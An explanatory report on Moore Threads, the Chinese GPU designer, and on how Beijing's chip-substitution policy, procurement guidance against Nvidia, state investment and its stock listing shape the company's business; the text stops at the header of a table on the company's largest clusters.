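# Moore Threads and Beijing's push for compute self-sufficiency

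## Moore Threads and China's policy of replacing foreign AI chips

Moore Threads is a Beijing company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but training and running AI models requires the same kind of calculation, and GPUs have become the main hardware for AI. The American company Nvidia leads the world market. The United States restricts what Nvidia may sell to China, and the Chinese government wants AI in China to run on Chinese chips. Its policy of replacing foreign technology with Chinese products is called domestic substitution. Moore Threads presents itself as the company that can replace foreign GPUs, and people often call it "China's Nvidia".

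The nickname has some basis in the career of Zhang Jianzhong, the founder and chief executive, who ran Nvidia's business in China before he started the company in 2020. Some accounts put the founding in June of that year and others in October. According to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, the firm registered on 11 June 2020 and began operating in October after some months of preparation.

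For the first three years Zhang owned no shares on paper. His wife, Liu Shanshan, held about a third of the company at its founding and was listed in the official register as chair and general manager. Moore Threads says that she never worked there and that Zhang decided how to vote her shares. She transferred them to him for free in November 2023. The other co-founders are Zhou Yuan, Zhang Yubo and Wang Dong.

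### From desktop cards to data centres

From the start, Moore Threads has promoted what it calls the "full-function" GPU, in which one chip architecture handles AI calculations, graphics, physical simulation and scientific computing, and high-definition video. Many competing AI chips leave out graphics, and some do little besides neural-network arithmetic. Zhou defended the broader approach in Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026): "A full-function GPU should not only serve a single application scenario". The approach is reasonable because AI methods change quickly, and a flexible chip has a better chance of suiting next year's methods than a narrow one. It can also go into gaming PCs and design workstations as well as servers. The drawback is that circuits for rendering and video take up silicon that a pure AI chip could devote to AI.

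Moore Threads introduced its first products in March 2022, the MTT S60 card for desktop computers and the MTT S2000 card for servers. (A card is one GPU mounted on a board.) The MTT S80, a gaming card, followed. Moore Threads puts its speed on standard 32-bit arithmetic close to that of the RTX 3060, a mid-range Nvidia gaming card. That was respectable for a new company, but it had little to do with large-scale AI. The company moved towards that market with the MTT S4000, a data-centre GPU, and then the MTT S5000, its main data-centre product in 2026. Moore Threads markets the S5000 for both training large models and inference, which means running trained models.

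Data centres now drive Moore Threads' business. The company attributed its revenue growth in the first half of 2026 to AI demand and sales of complete computing clusters, as Chi (2026) reported in *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* for the state-run Global Times. It is also still developing graphics chips. The company earmarked about 2.5 billion yuan from its 2025 share sale for its next AI chip and almost the same amount for its next graphics chip. It presented an AI chip, Huashan, and a graphics chip, Lushan, at a developer conference in December 2025, and Nikkei Asia's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* reported plans to mass-produce both in 2026. TechSpot's *Moore Threads teases gaming GPU with up to 64GB of VRAM* (2026) still described Lushan as an upcoming product in November 2026.

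### Clusters, and the cost of leaving CUDA

A single GPU cannot train a large AI model because the model does not fit into its memory and the arithmetic would take far too long. Engineers therefore divide the work among hundreds or thousands of networked GPUs, called a cluster. Each GPU calculates its share and exchanges results with the others before the next step. The network matters nearly as much as the chips, because a slow connection or one faulty card can delay all the others.

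Moore Threads sells whole clusters, including the servers, storage, networking and software, under the brand KUAE. The original KUAE cluster had 125 servers with eight S4000 cards each, or 1,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs*. The company later raised the maximum to 10,000. The current version uses eight S5000s per server, and in *MTT KUAE* the company promises construction in 30 days. In July 2026 it showed the MTT C256, which links 256 GPUs into one computing unit, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026). In September it announced a 100,000-GPU cluster with JD Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider. The company said that no leading Chinese AI cloud provider had yet used domestic GPUs on that scale, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*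 (2026).

Chinese announcements usually give the size of a cluster in cards, but card count alone doesn't determine how much work a cluster can do. Ten thousand weak cards may do less than two thousand strong ones, and a poor network wastes some of the capacity of either. When the 10,000-card version of KUAE appeared, Tom's Hardware noted in *Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads can now scale to 10,000 processors* that its actual performance was unknown. The links between S4000 cards were also far slower than the 900 gigabytes per second that Nvidia's equivalent then offered, although Tom's Hardware added that such a weak GPU probably didn't need faster links.

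Software is the other obstacle, and arguably the harder one to overcome. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. A program written for CUDA relies on Nvidia's compiler, its libraries of ready-made routines and, at the lowest level, instructions that only Nvidia's chips can execute. A firm that buys another make of GPU has to move its programs to another platform. Part of that work is translating code, but much of it is testing. A routine may be missing, results may differ in the last decimal places, or code that ran fast on the old chip may run slowly on the new one. Engineers who have spent years with CUDA must learn a new platform while expensive hardware is only partly used. The price of a card doesn't include these costs, so a GPU with a lower price can easily cost more overall.

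The lock-in is only partial, because most AI developers never write CUDA code themselves. They use PyTorch, a free programming framework that passes calculations to the underlying software. If a chipmaker connects its own software to PyTorch, these developers avoid most of the rewriting. Large AI developers would still have to rewrite the specialised code they tune by hand for speed.

MUSA is Moore Threads' counterpart to CUDA. It covers both the architecture of the chips and their software, which includes a compiler, libraries, tools for finding errors and bottlenecks, and Musify, a program that translates existing CUDA code. *China's Moore Threads polishes homegrown CUDA alternative*, from Tom's Hardware, suggested that Musify probably translates the code as it runs. Moore Threads advertises direct support for PyTorch and other common AI tools and promises "near-zero-effort code migration".

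That promise comes from a product page and deserves some suspicion, since translated code can run but perform poorly. In its prospectus, where overstatement carries legal risk, Moore Threads conceded that it trails Nvidia in research strength, accumulated technology and its ecosystem of products and customers. The company counts more than 800,000 MUSA developers, a figure that Chi repeated, but a developer who once downloaded the tools is much less valuable to a platform than one who builds products on it. Compatibility also has a longer-term drawback, because as long as customers write for CUDA and translate afterwards, Nvidia sets the standard and Moore Threads has to keep up.

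### The Entity List

In October 2023 the US government added Moore Threads to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American goods and technology without a licence. The listing makes it harder for the company to get the inputs it needs, but does not stop it from designing or selling chips. In its prospectus, Moore Threads acknowledges "certain" restrictions on buying US-made materials, and on buying or using intellectual property and development tools that contain American technology.

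The design tools and intellectual property probably matter more than the materials. Chip designers need specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, and American companies lead the market for it. Designers also license finished blocks of circuitry, known as IP, to avoid designing every part of a chip from scratch. A company without access to either has to find substitutes or build its own. Moore Threads owns no factory. It pays foundries to make its chips and other contractors to package, test and mount them, so its output depends on what those firms are able and willing to do for a company on the list.

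Moore Threads' disclosures do not make clear how much damage the sanctions listing has done. The company reports that it has adjusted its supply chain, and warns that new suppliers may cost more and that further sanctions could, in an extreme case, cause a steep fall in revenue. It does not name any lost supplier in that warning. Its advance payments, mainly to suppliers of materials, rose from about 48 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 1.13 billion yuan in mid-2025. The company attributes this partly to growth and partly to changed circumstances that oblige it to order early and pay up front. The increase is consistent with having fewer suppliers to choose from, but sales were also rising fast, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

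American policy has also helped the company. In the same month, Washington extended its export controls to the A800 and H800, two Nvidia chips then on sale in China, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Moore Threads' chips became harder to make, but Chinese customers also found it harder to buy chips from its main competitor, Nvidia. By July 2026, Moore Threads and Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker, were racing to fill the gap left by the export controls, according to Cao (2026) in *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*.

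### What the five-year plan asks for

The most authoritative statement of Beijing's policy is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's leadership issued recommendations for it in October 2025, and much of the foreign commentary rests on that earlier document. The final outline appeared after the national legislature's session in March 2026, and Hubei Daily printed it on 14 March as *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026). The industry reads such texts closely, and within a week the trade newspaper China Electronics News had collected the passages on semiconductors in *“十五五”规划纲要中的半导体蓝图* (2026).

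The strongest language in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, is in the chapter on core technologies, where the government undertakes to "adopt unconventional measures to drive decisive breakthroughs" in a short list of fields headed by integrated circuits. Elsewhere it commits to better manufacturing at both mature and advanced levels, Chinese equipment and materials for chip factories, and high-performance processors and memory. In a separate list of frontier technologies, it promises to "develop high-performance AI chips and highly available basic software stacks". The mention of software suggests that the planners, too, see CUDA as part of the problem.

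Other passages concern demand. The government plans to study the construction of very large AI clusters, encourage public bodies to buy or rent computing power, speed up the growth of an "independent, controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software, and increase state purchases of products that Chinese firms have developed themselves. These measures reflect a principle in the chapter on core technologies that practical use should drive technical breakthroughs. Applied to GPUs, it means that customers should start using Chinese chips before they are as good as Nvidia's, because only real use exposes faults and allows software to mature. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that early customers bear some of the burden of improving the product.

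None of these passages sets a target share for Chinese chips, mentions Nvidia or singles out a company. The plan sets a direction, which officials turn into purchasing rules and instructions such as the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres.

The plan calls this approach the "new whole-of-nation system". Nikkei Asia translates the term as "new national system" and describes it as bringing together the state, private firms and financial institutions. The older model is the state-run programme that produced China's atomic bomb and first satellite. In the new version, the government chooses the problems and assembles the participants, while companies, many of them private, do much of the work. The plan also calls for more venture capital and for support to technology firms that want to list their shares or issue bonds. In a 2024 analysis, MERICS saw a tension between state direction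 and market-led innovation, and doubted whether competing firms would share what they have. This doubt applies with some force to GPUs, where several firms are developing separate chips and software for the same customers.

Three government bodies matter most for AI chips. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, reports to the legislature each year on the national plan. In 2021 it launched a project to link the country's computing centres into one network and do more of the processing in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees electronics manufacturers and telecoms operators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and generative AI, which gives it authority over the internet companies that buy AI chips in bulk. It can also treat foreign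 hardware as a security issue. A separate state testing body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, has certified the chip inside the S5000 as secure and reliable, which Moore Threads advertises prominently.

This support is for Chinese chips in general, so Moore Threads has to compete for its share. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, designs AI chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and has resources that no start-up can match. Cambricon, founded by former professors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concentrates on AI chips. MetaX, Biren and Enflame are closer to Moore Threads in age and size, and together the four make up the "four little dragons" of Chinese GPUs. The other three have also sought money at about the same time as Moore Threads: MetaX listed in Shanghai in late 2025 and Biren in Hong Kong in January 2026, while Enflame was planning to raise US$893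 million in Shanghai, according to *China GPU race, Part 2* (Li, 2026). Moore Threads differs from these rivals mainly in its full-function design, but a buyer who needs only AI computing has no particular reason to pay for the graphics functions.

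## How Beijing steers buyers away from Nvidia

Officials get firms to buy Chinese chips largely through guidance. These instructions are often oral or unpublished, and firms have reason to follow them even though they are not in any law. Guidance is hard to study from outside because most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and the agencies rarely comment. The approved lists for public buyers are better documented.

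### State-funded data centres

The broadest known instruction concerns data centres that receive public money. In November 2025 two unnamed sources told Reuters that new projects with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed and cancel plans to buy more. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The guidance covered the H20, then the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell to China, and the more powerful H200 and B200, which grey-market traders supplied despite a US ban.

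A developer building a 2,000-GPU centre with a small grant from a city government might have installed 200 Nvidia cards and ordered 1,800 more when the project is 20% complete. The developer would have to remove the 200 cards and cancel the order. The building and power supply would still be usable, but the developer would need Chinese GPUs, compatible servers and engineers who can move the software off CUDA. If no cards had arrived yet, the loss would be much smaller. Chips are usually installed late, so a 30% threshold probably affects many projects while they still have little hardware to lose.

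Now suppose the same centre is 70% complete, with 1,400 Nvidia cards installed and 600 on order. No outcome is automatic, and officials might let the developer finish as planned, allow the 1,400 cards to stay but require Chinese ones for the rest, or order all of them out. The second option would be awkward because GPUs from different makers don't easily train one model together, so the centre would probably end up with two separate clusters. Reuters' sources did not say what criteria officials use or how they measure completion. A developer in this position has good reason to stop ordering from Nvidia while waiting for an answer, so the guidance can change purchases before officials rule on the project.

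It is unclear how much construction the guidance affects, because Reuters' sources did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. A nationwide rule would reach a large part of the market, since most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data-centre projects since 2021. The sources did not identify the bodies that issued the guidance, and the CAC and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters.

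Authorities reportedly enforce the policy by giving developers direct orders. One source said a private company in a north-western province had taken state money and planned to use Nvidia chips, but its project stopped before construction began. Reuters mentioned no formal penalty, although an authority that funds part of a project can presumably threaten to withdraw the money.

The guidance went further than an earlier quota. In August 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that publicly owned computing centres had to get more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers, a requirement that grew out of a 2024 target in Shanghai. Under that quota, the imaginary centre could still have bought almost 1,000 Nvidia cards for its most demanding work and used the Chinese cards for easier jobs. Under a complete ban, the operator has to make the Chinese hardware work for the demanding jobs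 too.

Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so China has offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. If an Nvidia cluster used 10 million yuan of electricity a year and a Chinese cluster needed 15 million yuan's worth to do the same work, a 50% subsidy would cut the Chinese cluster's bill to 7.5 million. At that rate, Chinese chips cost no more to power than Nvidia's as long as they use no more than twice the electricity. The subsidy doesn't cover the cost of moving software, which is a bigger worry for many buyers.

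### Private buyers and the H200

Large internet companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for their own data centres, so conditions attached to public money don't necessarily reach them. In 2025 officials relied on persuasion instead. Washington had reauthorised sales of chips that American companies made specially for China, in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials cited security concerns and discouraged the big technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had gone further and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The instructions went to particular companies and were not published, but they came from the companies' own regulator.

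Beijing had firmer control over purchases of the H200 because a Chinese company that wants the chips on the mainland needs an American export licence and then Chinese permission to import them. The export licence became much easier to get. After talks between the two governments, President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the US began to review applications individually. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

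*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The US had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Chinese authorities were issuing import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), so they could enforce the policy at the border without publishing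 a ban.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and other small quantities had come in through intermediaries, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The Information, a technology publication, had reported in July that total approvals might stay below 200,000. It also reported that officials would allow the chips for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

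This division of labour makes sense for Beijing. The H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match, and these matter most in training. Blocking it entirely would slow down the AI companies that Beijing also wants to succeed. Inference is an easier market for Chinese chips to enter, because many inference jobs run on small groups of GPUs, so a weak network between servers does less harm. Moore Threads sells the S5000 for both purposes, but the policy protects it more in inference than in training.

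On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She did not say whether the halt was permanent. She also gave no reason for it, so it would be wrong to attribute it to Beijing alone. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

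That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. Kessler's testimony also implies that nearly all the chips arrived after mid-July, so few of them could have been counted in earlier quarters. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sales to China, or perhaps the estimate of 600,000 is too high. The estimate is therefore uncertain, though the general picture of chips held up in Hong Kong doesn't depend on the exact number.

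Companies have kept trying to buy from Nvidia. By the end of October, a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful card that complies with US export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of those orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). That would still be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. The orders suggest that these companies still prefer Nvidia despite official discouragement.

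### Approved lists for public buyers

Beijing uses a different mechanism for ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions. Its long-running Xinchuang programme aims to replace foreign technology in government systems, and previously focused on ordinary processors from Intel and AMD and on Oracle's databases. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the MIIT had added AI chips to the programme's list of approved products for the first time. Agarwal named Huawei and Cambricon as the suppliers in *China turns to domestic AI chips*.

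Public bodies receive the list as a purchasing guide. It is meant to encourage them to put Chinese AI processors first, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*, which is a weaker demand than the ban for state-funded data centres. The MIIT approved the chips shortly before Washington agreed to H200 exports on 8 December, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*. Government customers therefore had a reason to consider alternatives to Nvidia even before its better chip became legal to export.

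Moore Threads may be on this list, but confirming that would require the list itself. Tom's Hardware wrote that it contained only Huawei and Cambricon, while Stratfor's *China* (2025) referred to "Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies". Both were summarising the same Financial Times report.

Moore Threads' position is clearer in the national "security and reliability" evaluation, a separate scheme with published results. Under it, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a second state centre, which handles secrecy-related assessments, test products for use in sensitive sectors. The scheme already covered computers, servers, operating systems and databases. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) reported that the two centres published their first results for AI chips on 26 May 2026. Nine chips from seven companies received a Level I certificate,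 valid for three years. Huawei and Alibaba had two each, and Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads had one each.

Moore Threads' certified chip is the PH100. It is the company's only entry on the list, so it is presumably the certified chip inside the S5000. Chi said in August that the company's first computing clusters had passed the evaluation, but the May results cover chips, and a GPU's certificate doesn't extend to the servers, network and software around it. Chi may have meant only that the clusters contain a certified chip. The results don't show that Moore Threads has approval for a complete system, if a buyer needs it.

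The certificate makes a chip easier for sensitive public customers to buy, but it doesn't oblige anyone to order one. A company's absence from the results doesn't prove that its product failed. Cambricon, Enflame and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin were all absent in May, but an anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies can choose whether to submit their chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Cambricon's absence is a reason not to read the results as a ranking, because it was one of the two companies named in December.

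### How far the controls bind

Chinese restrictions on an American chipmaker have worked before. In 2023 Beijing banned products from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, from critical infrastructure, and two years later Micron decided to leave the market for server chips in China. The guidance on AI chips is less public than the Micron ban, which targeted one supplier, and buyers who follow it have to give up hardware that Chinese companies cannot yet fully replace.

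The best evidence that Nvidia chips still have a place in Chinese plans is a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Reporters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. They found projects and equipment deals worth more than 23 billion yuan (a little over $3 billion) built around restricted Nvidia processors such as the H100, H200 and H800. Some of the buyers were universities, regional computing centres and ventures with local government backing, the kinds of customer that a rule on state funding ought to cover.

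The total is limited as evidence because it includes buildings and power systems as well as chips, and combines plans and signed contracts with finished installations. For example, a facility in Gansu, in the north-west, was expecting thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they arrived. The investigation also concerned American export controls. Reuters did not check each project against the Chinese guidance, and some may have passed the 30% mark in time, won an exemption or received no state money.

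Even so, the documents are hard to reconcile with a strict nationwide ban that everyone obeys. An organisation that was sure it would be punished probably wouldn't name a forbidden chip in a procurement notice. Local officials may be interpreting the guidance loosely, or it may apply in fewer places than the first reports suggested. A local government may care more about getting an AI centre running soon than about a ministry's goal of a strong Chinese chip industry in ten years.

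Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen, but outside estimates still put it well above zero. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia for most of this period, said its share had dropped from 95% to zero in 2025. That claim serves Nvidia's commercial interests because it supports the argument that export controls hand the market to Chinese rivals. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 55% for 2025 as a whole, and the research firm IDC estimated 34% of shipments in the first half of 2026. These figures can't be treated as a single series, because Nvidia's statements concern its own ability to sell data-centre chips in China, while the outside estimates may include other products and routes. They are still consistent with a substantial flow of Nvidia hardware after the guidance took effect. Part of the decline must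 also be due to Washington's restrictions on the same chips, which began in 2022.

### What Moore Threads has gained

No public source links a particular Moore Threads order to any of these controls, though the company's sales have risen since they appeared. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 3.29 billion yuan, more than four times that of the same period of 2025, according to 张 (2026), in *利好！国产GPU龙头摩尔线程，20000卡全功能GPU产品交付，将主要用于大模型训练*. Data-centre products brought in about 97.5% of revenue in the first half, so nearly all of the company's business is now in the market that the guidance protects. This is consistent with a large benefit from policy, but also with a boom in AI spending while American rules limit the main competitor.

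On 6 December 2026 Moore Threads announced that it had supplied 20,000 S5000s for a single cluster, its biggest so far, and that all of them were installed and switched on. The customer plans to use them mainly to train large models, the work for which Chinese buyers have most wanted Nvidia's chips. Moore Threads did not name the customer, which ordered through equipment makers and distributors, so outsiders can't tell whether the project received state money or whether the buyer would have chosen Nvidia if it could.

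Huawei is better placed to benefit than Moore Threads. Every account of the December procurement list names it, and two of its chips have security certificates. Reuters also named it as a likely winner from the November guidance, while placing Moore Threads among the smaller start-ups. This is evidence about access to customers, but it doesn't show how many extra chips either company sold. Cambricon's results suggest that official approval may not be decisive. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 6 billion yuan, roughly three and a half times that of Moore Threads, although it had no certificate from the May evaluation. Chi attributed the growth to business with financial and internet companies.

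Steering buyers away from Nvidia also doesn't itself produce more Chinese chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst told Kok and colleagues. When every Chinese supplier has a queue, a customer turned away from Nvidia has to join one, and the supplier's sales rise only when a foundry can make the chips.

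## State investment and publicly backed computing centres

Public money can reach Moore Threads through state-backed investors that buy its shares and publicly backed computing centres that buy its GPUs. The investments are fairly easy to trace because a company that lists in Shanghai has to name its shareholders, but GPU orders are much harder to trace because they often pass through several other firms before they reach Moore Threads.

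### State-linked shareholders

In its prospectus, Moore Threads classes only three shareholders as state-owned: Shenzhen Capital Group, a fund from the city of Weifang and an investment arm of China Construction Bank. Together they held 1.89% of the company before the share sale. That figure understates the state's role because Chinese rules do not count limited partnerships as state shareholders, even if public bodies fund them, and many of Moore Threads' investors are limited partnerships.

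Guosheng Capital, an investment firm set up by a state-owned group in Shanghai, held 4.9% through such a partnership and nominated one of the seven directors. A China Mobile fund held 2.1%, a fund belonging to the state conglomerate China Merchants held 0.8%, and a fund from Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, held 0.25%. Together with the three official state shareholders, these investors held almost 10%. This total is approximate because it includes any private money in these funds and leaves out smaller funds whose ownership is less clear. Zhang controlled 36% of the shares, so the state-linked investors could influence the company but not control it.

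Some of the state funds' money went to existing shareholders instead of chip design. The China Mobile fund paid 500 million yuan in 2022, but 100 million of that went to the founders' holding partnership for existing shares. In November 2023, a month after the US sanctions listing, Zhongguancun Science City's fund bought its whole stake from a Lenovo fund for 50 million yuan. Purchases like these help a start-up indirectly, because investors are more willing to put money in if they can later get it out.

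The state investments also made commercial sense. At the price of the 2025 share sale, the China Mobile fund's stake was worth about 970 million yuan, nearly twice what it had cost. Tencent and other private investors had also bought shares. A state fund may want both to support a national chipmaker and to make a profit, and its shareholding doesn't show which mattered more.

### The share sale

Moore Threads raised far more on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's technology board, which admits some unprofitable companies. The listing route it chose requires an expected market value of at least 1.5 billion yuan, revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the latest year, and research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years. Moore Threads had spent more than six times its revenue on research.

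The exchange accepted the application on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 26 September. The national securities regulator registered the sale on 30 October, and trading began on 5 December. Five months is quick for a Chinese listing, and the speed was arguably a form of state support. The company sold 70 million new shares at 114.28 yuan each, raising 8.0 billion yuan before costs.

It reserved a fifth of the shares for selected "strategic" investors. Six of these were state-owned firms or funds:

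| Investor | State owner or backer | Million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Electronics Holding's industrial investment arm | City of Beijing | 300.0 |
| Tianyi Capital | China Telecom | 72.0 |
| Southern Industry Asset Management | China South Industries, a defence group | 51.4 |
| Huishan State-owned Investment Holding | Huishan district, Wuxi | 51.4 |
| Structural reform fund for state-owned enterprises, phase II | Central state-owned companies and other public investors | 51.4 |
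| Hefei Innovation Technology Venture Capital | City of Hefei | 40.0 |

Together they paid about 566 million yuan, or 7% of the offering. The China Insurance Investment Fund paid another 500 million. It is harder to classify because the central government approved its creation, but much of its money comes from insurance companies, only some of which are state-owned. Counting it as state money would raise the share to 13%. The total leaves out CITIC Securities, the bank that managed the sale, because exchange rules required it to buy 2%.

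Five of the six investors in the table qualified as large companies, or their subsidiaries, that had a strategic relationship with Moore Threads or wanted long-term cooperation with it. This makes China Telecom, which runs data centres, a possible customer as well as an investor, but the category doesn't require investors to place orders. The investors agreed to hold their shares for 12 months from the listing, so they have been free to sell since early December 2026.

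### Grants

Direct subsidies have been small by comparison. Chinese companies normally record grants under "other income", and Moore Threads' audited accounts list 0.6 million yuan of it in 2022, 32.0 million in 2023, 41.8 million in 2024 and 20.0 million in the first half of 2025. The total of about 94 million yuan is roughly 2% of the company's research spending over the same period. Grants may make up less than that total, because other income can include some tax benefits.

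Moore Threads also carries out research projects for the state. In 2024 it became the sole contractor on one for the NDRC, the state planning agency, and began leading another for the industry ministry. Beijing's science commission has ordered three more since 2021, and the company led two of them. The prospectus identifies the national projects only as "A" and "B" and does not give sums for any of the five.

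Government grants may matter more to Moore Threads in future. The company told investors that it might make its first annual profit in 2027, but that forecast included 307 million yuan in grants, more than three times its total "other income" over the previous three and a half years. Without the grants, it expected to do little better than break even.

### How an order reaches Moore Threads

An intelligent-computing centre, as a data centre built for AI is called in China, usually starts with a project company. A local government fund, a telecoms operator or a private developer puts in some of the capital, and banks lend much of the rest. The project company hires contractors to build the centre and install the servers, then rents out computing power by the hour or month to AI developers, universities and local businesses. Some cities give small firms vouchers towards the rent, so public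 money can help pay for using a centre as well as building it.

Moore Threads committed 30 million yuan for a 22% stake in Beijing Shudao Zhisuan, a computing-services company founded in September 2023. An investment partnership with Zhongguancun in its name holds 51%, a fund named after Beijing's Chaoyang district holds 15%, and Zhipu, a developer of large AI models, holds 7%. A chipmaker has an obvious interest in ties to a company that buys hardware and a developer that might rent it, though the list of owners doesn't show whose chips Shudao Zhisuan uses.

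The main financial risk is that too few customers rent the cards. A hypothetical centre that costs 500 million yuan, has hardware that lasts five years, and spends 30 million a year on power and staff must earn 130 million a year to break even, excluding interest. If it would earn 200 million a year fully rented, it breaks even at 65% occupancy. At 25%, it earns 50 million and loses 80 million a year. The owner and its lenders bear that loss because Moore Threads has already sold the GPUs, but the company loses later sales if the owner doesn't order again.

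Moore Threads sells both directly and through distributors. To supply a complete KUAE cluster, it has to buy servers and network equipment itself. In 2024 it spent 296 million yuan on such equipment from one supplier and its affiliates. In other cases it supplies only the GPUs. CITIC Securities wrote in its sponsor's letter for the Moore Threads listing that distributors usually sell the chips, system makers build them into finished products, and companies sell these under their own brands.

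Suppose a city-owned centre wants 2,000 GPUs. It might order 250 servers from a well-known brand, which orders the GPUs from a distributor, which buys them from Moore Threads. The chipmaker's accounts then show a sale to the distributor, so an outsider sees a private customer even though the city paid for the GPUs.

Moore Threads' five largest customers provided more than 80% of its revenue in every period from 2022 to mid-2025. This is consistent with a business that depends on a few large orders, as is the fall in revenue from 702 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 83 million in the third quarter. But if some of these customers are intermediaries, the figures don't show how many organisations use the chips or how much of the money was public. Revenue also includes sales that customers haven't yet paid for, and the amount they owed rose from 78 million yuan at the end of 2024 to 383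 million six months later.

A China Mobile order might not appear among related-party sales either. A shareholder normally counts as a related party only if it holds at least 5%, and none of the state-linked funds held that much when the company listed.

Any investor, public or private, would also want to know whether Moore Threads could have paid less elsewhere for what it bought from related parties. They supplied 36% of its purchases in 2024 and 28% in the first half of 2025. Relatives of Liu Shanshan, Zhang's wife, controlled the largest supplier of 2024, which sold the company 377 million yuan of materials, equipment and services. Relatives of Ma Fengxiang, the head of chip development, controlled another large supplier. CITIC Securities found no clearly unfair dealings but listed the dependence on related suppliers as a risk.

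### Investors' home cities

Local government funds in China often want the companies they back to invest locally. Moore Threads set up a subsidiary in Wuxi's Huishan district in February 2025, nine months before the district's investment company bought shares in Moore Threads. The subsidiary will use almost 2 billion yuan from the share sale for a research project rather than a computing centre. It will develop an AI system-on-chip, which combines a GPU and other processors on one piece of silicon.

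Moore Threads has broader ties to Beijing, its home city. Besides the shareholdings and the stake in Shudao Zhisuan, the city has listed a KUAE cluster in its official catalogue of major new equipment. Chinese authorities use such catalogues to encourage buyers to try domestic products with a short track record.

Hefei doesn't fit the pattern, because its fund bought 40 million yuan of shares but the prospectus lists no subsidiary or branch there. Wuxi may have invested as part of an agreement, or the district may have backed a company it already knew. The dates fit both explanations, and neither implies that a city promised to buy GPUs.

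### From 10,000 cards to 100,000

Moore Threads' largest announced clusters differ a great deal in how far they have got:

| Cluster | Cards | Owner or partners | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
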